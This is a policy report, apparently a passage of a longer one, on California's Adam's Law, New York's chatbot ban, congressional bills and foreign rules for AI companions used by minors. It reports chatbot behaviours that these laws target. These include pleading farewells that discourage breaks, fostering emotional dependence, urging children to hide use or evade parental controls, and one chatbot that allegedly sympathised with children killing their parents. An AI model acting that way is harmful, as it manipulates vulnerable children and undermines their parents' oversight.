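Under Adam's Law, companies must have a protocol that refers children to a crisis service. They must do more when they determine that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. In that case, a company must do at least one of two things:

1. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so. The company must not do this if it would risk serious harm to the child.

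2. Give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service.

The company chooses whether to notify a linked parent, and it can comply with the law by offering only the crisis line every time. The press release from the legislators who wrote the bill describes "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat, which overstates what the law requires before a child comes to harm.

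For the gay 15-year-old whose father might throw him out, the crisis line is the better option, because it puts him in touch with a trained person outside the home. The exception for serious harm also protects him, provided the company recognises the danger from what he has written. For parents like Megan Garcia, who were already taking their son to a therapist, an alert could have provided the information they lacked. A stricter rule would have required both steps unless there was evidence of danger at home, but California left that judgement to the companies.

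Parents get a firmer right only after serious harm has occurred. If a company knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account in that time. Those records would help a bereaved family find out what happened and sue.

### Duties on design

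California began with much lighter rules in SB 243, its first chatbot statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). If a reasonable person might mistake a chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, publish details of that protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

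SB 243 added three duties towards users whom the company knows to be minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A company whose chatbot carried on a written romance with a teenager would probably have complied if the chatbot never told the teenager to do anything. The statute doesn't mention parents.

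Adam's Law repeals those three duties and replaces them with much stricter ones. The replacements begin on 1 July 2027, but the repeal seems to take effect on 1 January, because the section containing it has no later starting date. If so, California teenagers will have fewer specific protections during those six months than they have now, although the rules on suicide protocols will still apply.

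From July, companies that admit minors must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, many of which researchers have observed. They include discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return often, as chatbots did in the pleading farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The list also includes claiming to have feelings, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

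Two of the rules protect parents' role. A chatbot may not discourage a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or an appropriate adult, and it may not encourage a child to get round parental controls or hide their use of the chatbot. In one Texas lawsuit, a chatbot allegedly sympathised with children who kill their parents over screen time. That response would have been a much clearer breach of these rules than of SB 243. An exception lets chatbots give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so a child endangered by a parent can still get help.

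| | California (from July 2027) | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Banned |
| Claims to be human or have feelings | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Banned, including in character |
| Flattery | Only praise that is excessive for the context | Any flattery |
| Personal opinions | No rule | Banned |
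| Memory | Off unless a parent allows it, with looser rules from 16 | No use of personal matters after 12 hours or in a later session |
| Time limits | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| What parents can do | Change the defaults, and block access under 16 | Nothing under this law |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and families of children who come to harm | The attorney general |

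California requires companies to take "reasonable measures," a standard that allows for mistakes and so suits a technology whose replies nobody can fully predict. New York makes it unlawful to provide the features at all, so a single flattering reply to a 16-year-old might count as a violation there. In California, a court would ask what the company had done to prevent that reply.

Newsom defended the approach at a press conference, saying that "parents can't compete" with the engineering or the algorithms. By that reasoning, limiting what the product may do is fairer than expecting each family to supervise it. The approach also means that state officials rather than parents decide how warm a chatbot may be.

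### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot in California, a company must assess the risks to children, document its methods, and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. It must also publish a child safety policy. An independent auditor must check whether the company follows the law. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's release, whichever is later, and further audits are due every two years after that. The lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The company may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings.

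Parents will see only the high-level summary of the report that the company has to post online. The company must also send a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can demand the whole report for cause but must keep it confidential. A parent could learn from the online summary that a chatbot passed, but probably not how often it failed a test.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to carry out audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers many specialised companion apps, since the winning bid for Character.AI's whole platform was a little over $32 million. For several years, teenagers may therefore be using audited general assistants but unaudited companion apps.

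Earlier drafts of Adam's Law contained stricter provisions that were dropped from the final text. One draft imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Others would have sent every full audit report to the attorney general, required an annual public report on the audits, and let families seek punitive damages.

Companies can avoid most of the law by excluding minors. They must then verify users' ages by a stronger method than asking them, and publish how they do it. Where the phone's age signal is missing, as in a browser, Eichen and Leong expect regulations under California's social media law to set the standard for checking age. The state attorney general proposed those regulations in May 2026 and is due to finish them by the end of the year. A company that does not want to check ages can treat every user as a child, but few adults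 would accept a two-hour limit that only a parent can lift.

### Who can sue, and over what

In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional one. For a violation affecting 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if it was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional. Penalties of that size might close a small app but would have little effect on OpenAI.

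A child who suffers actual harm can also sue for damages. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A parent can sue on the child's behalf but has no claim of their own. If a chatbot persuaded a boy to hide it from his mother for a year and he came to no harm, she could not sue under Adam's Law, and only a prosecutor could act.

The law also bars companies from selling a child's personal information gathered through a chatbot or using it to target advertising, although they may show labelled adverts based on the current session. The law doesn't define selling, so a court might have to decide whether it includes transferring chats to a buyer in a bankruptcy, which attorneys general feared Character.AI might do.

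### Congress

On 29 June 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. The act would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and to provide new parental controls, including for AI chatbots (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as more than a dozen bills in one. The act would also restrict messaging for children and require age checks on pornographic sites.

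Late in the negotiations, the sponsors removed language that would have required verifiable parental consent for the safeguards and parental tools. They also changed the bill to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". California's defaults and New York's bans would therefore probably survive it.

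The House bill leaves out the duty of care that several senators wanted, which would legally require platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Some senators had called the House package "toothless" before a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own in August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that those bills cover addictive design and chatbots. The two chambers have not yet agreed, and at the end of October Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. For now, a teenager's legal protection depends mostly on the state she lives in.

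### Free speech and federal pre-emption

Companies and civil liberties groups argue that many of these laws violate the First Amendment. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Roll Call that the government may act against people who use a service to cause harm but may not redesign the places where people speak. EFF objects that both the House bill and Senator Markey's bill would push services into checking everyone's age.

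No court has yet ruled on New York's chatbot ban or on Adam's Law, so the best guide is litigation over social media. Courts have recently been more willing to side with the states. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic sites in 2025, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis argue in *netchoice* that the appeals court relied on horror stories and ignored evidence that the picture is more complicated.

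In Nebraska, a judge allowed the state to enforce part of a law that requires social platforms to give parents tools to monitor minors' messages with other users. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, appealed in July, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026). If the law survives the appeal, California's requirement that companies provide parental controls should be even easier to defend in court, because it doesn't require companies to show parents any messages, and a chatbot conversation has no other user whose words a parent would read.

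States have had less success in court with laws that tell companies what to say. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice is challenging New York's mental health warnings on social media as compelled speech, and that a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado. A notice that a chatbot is artificial is easier to defend because it states a plain fact. The warning SB 243 requires, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, is closer to the labels NetChoice is challenging.

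New York's list of barred features looks the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. A rule against personal opinions or flattery depends on what the chatbot writes, and American courts are usually most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. The state could reply that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case. California's limits on time, memory and notifications don't depend on content, so they would probably hold up better in court than the rules on romance or praise. A court could strike down some of California's rules and leave the others in force.

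In November 2026, NetChoice also sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The state's chatbot ban takes its age-check methods from the same part of the state's code. A NetChoice victory would not necessarily stop the ban, because the chatbot law has its own fallback rules on age checks.

The other threat is a federal executive order of December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that an order doesn't override state law as an act of Congress would. The order also exempts "child safety protections", which JCOTS gives as a reason why several states concentrated on minors. Some legislators may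 have written rules for teenagers partly because rules for everyone were riskier.

### Other countries

China has proposed giving parents the most oversight. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters, limit time and prevent spending. If a user talked explicitly of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

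These provisions would give parents back all of the powers except guidance, which no law can supply. But the draft would also give the state a great deal of control. It bars companions from producing content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the same system that shows parents a summary would also police what a teenager and a chatbot discuss.

Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Those aged 14 to 17 can agree to the use of their own data if the explanation is easy to understand, so most of the teenagers in this debate decide for themselves. Italy's data protection authority took action against Replika, and that action did not depend on a parent's complaint.

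In a November 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 across the European Union for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agrees. Parents would then decide for 14- and 15-year-olds, who can decide for themselves in Italy. The resolution is not binding, and any such rule would need a proposal from the European Commission.

Australia's rules give parents almost no role. Under industry codes that the regulator, eSafety, registered in September 2025, companion chatbots must check users' ages and keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The codes took effect in March 2026. They don't restrict affectionate relationships that avoid those subjects, so they leave emotional dependence to companies and families.

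Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they create, but not those that only hold private conversations. In February 2026, the government said it would close this gap by giving all chatbot providers duties over illegal content. Under its separate plan to ban romantic chatbots for under-18s, neither companies nor parents could choose to allow them.

### Evidence of effect

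There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has changed what teenagers do or what their parents know. SB 243, one of the oldest, is less than a year old. Bot Mutiny found no enforcement action, regulation or court ruling under New York's ban two days after Hochul signed it, but the law had not yet taken effect.

The laws may have influenced companies before anyone enforced them. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243. But the company was also facing a federal inquiry and lawsuits from bereaved families, and SB 243 didn't require it to end those chats, so the law probably played only a small part in the decision.

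California will publish the first official figures. From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting it, and a referral doesn't show whether the user contacted the service.

The different starting dates offer a better test. New York's rules begin in January 2027 and California's main ones that July, while many states have no comparable law. Researchers could survey teenagers in all three groups before January, in the spring and in the autumn about how long they spend with chatbots, whether they have moved to another app, and how much they tell their parents. If California's defaults work as intended, more parents there should know by the autumn which companion their child uses.
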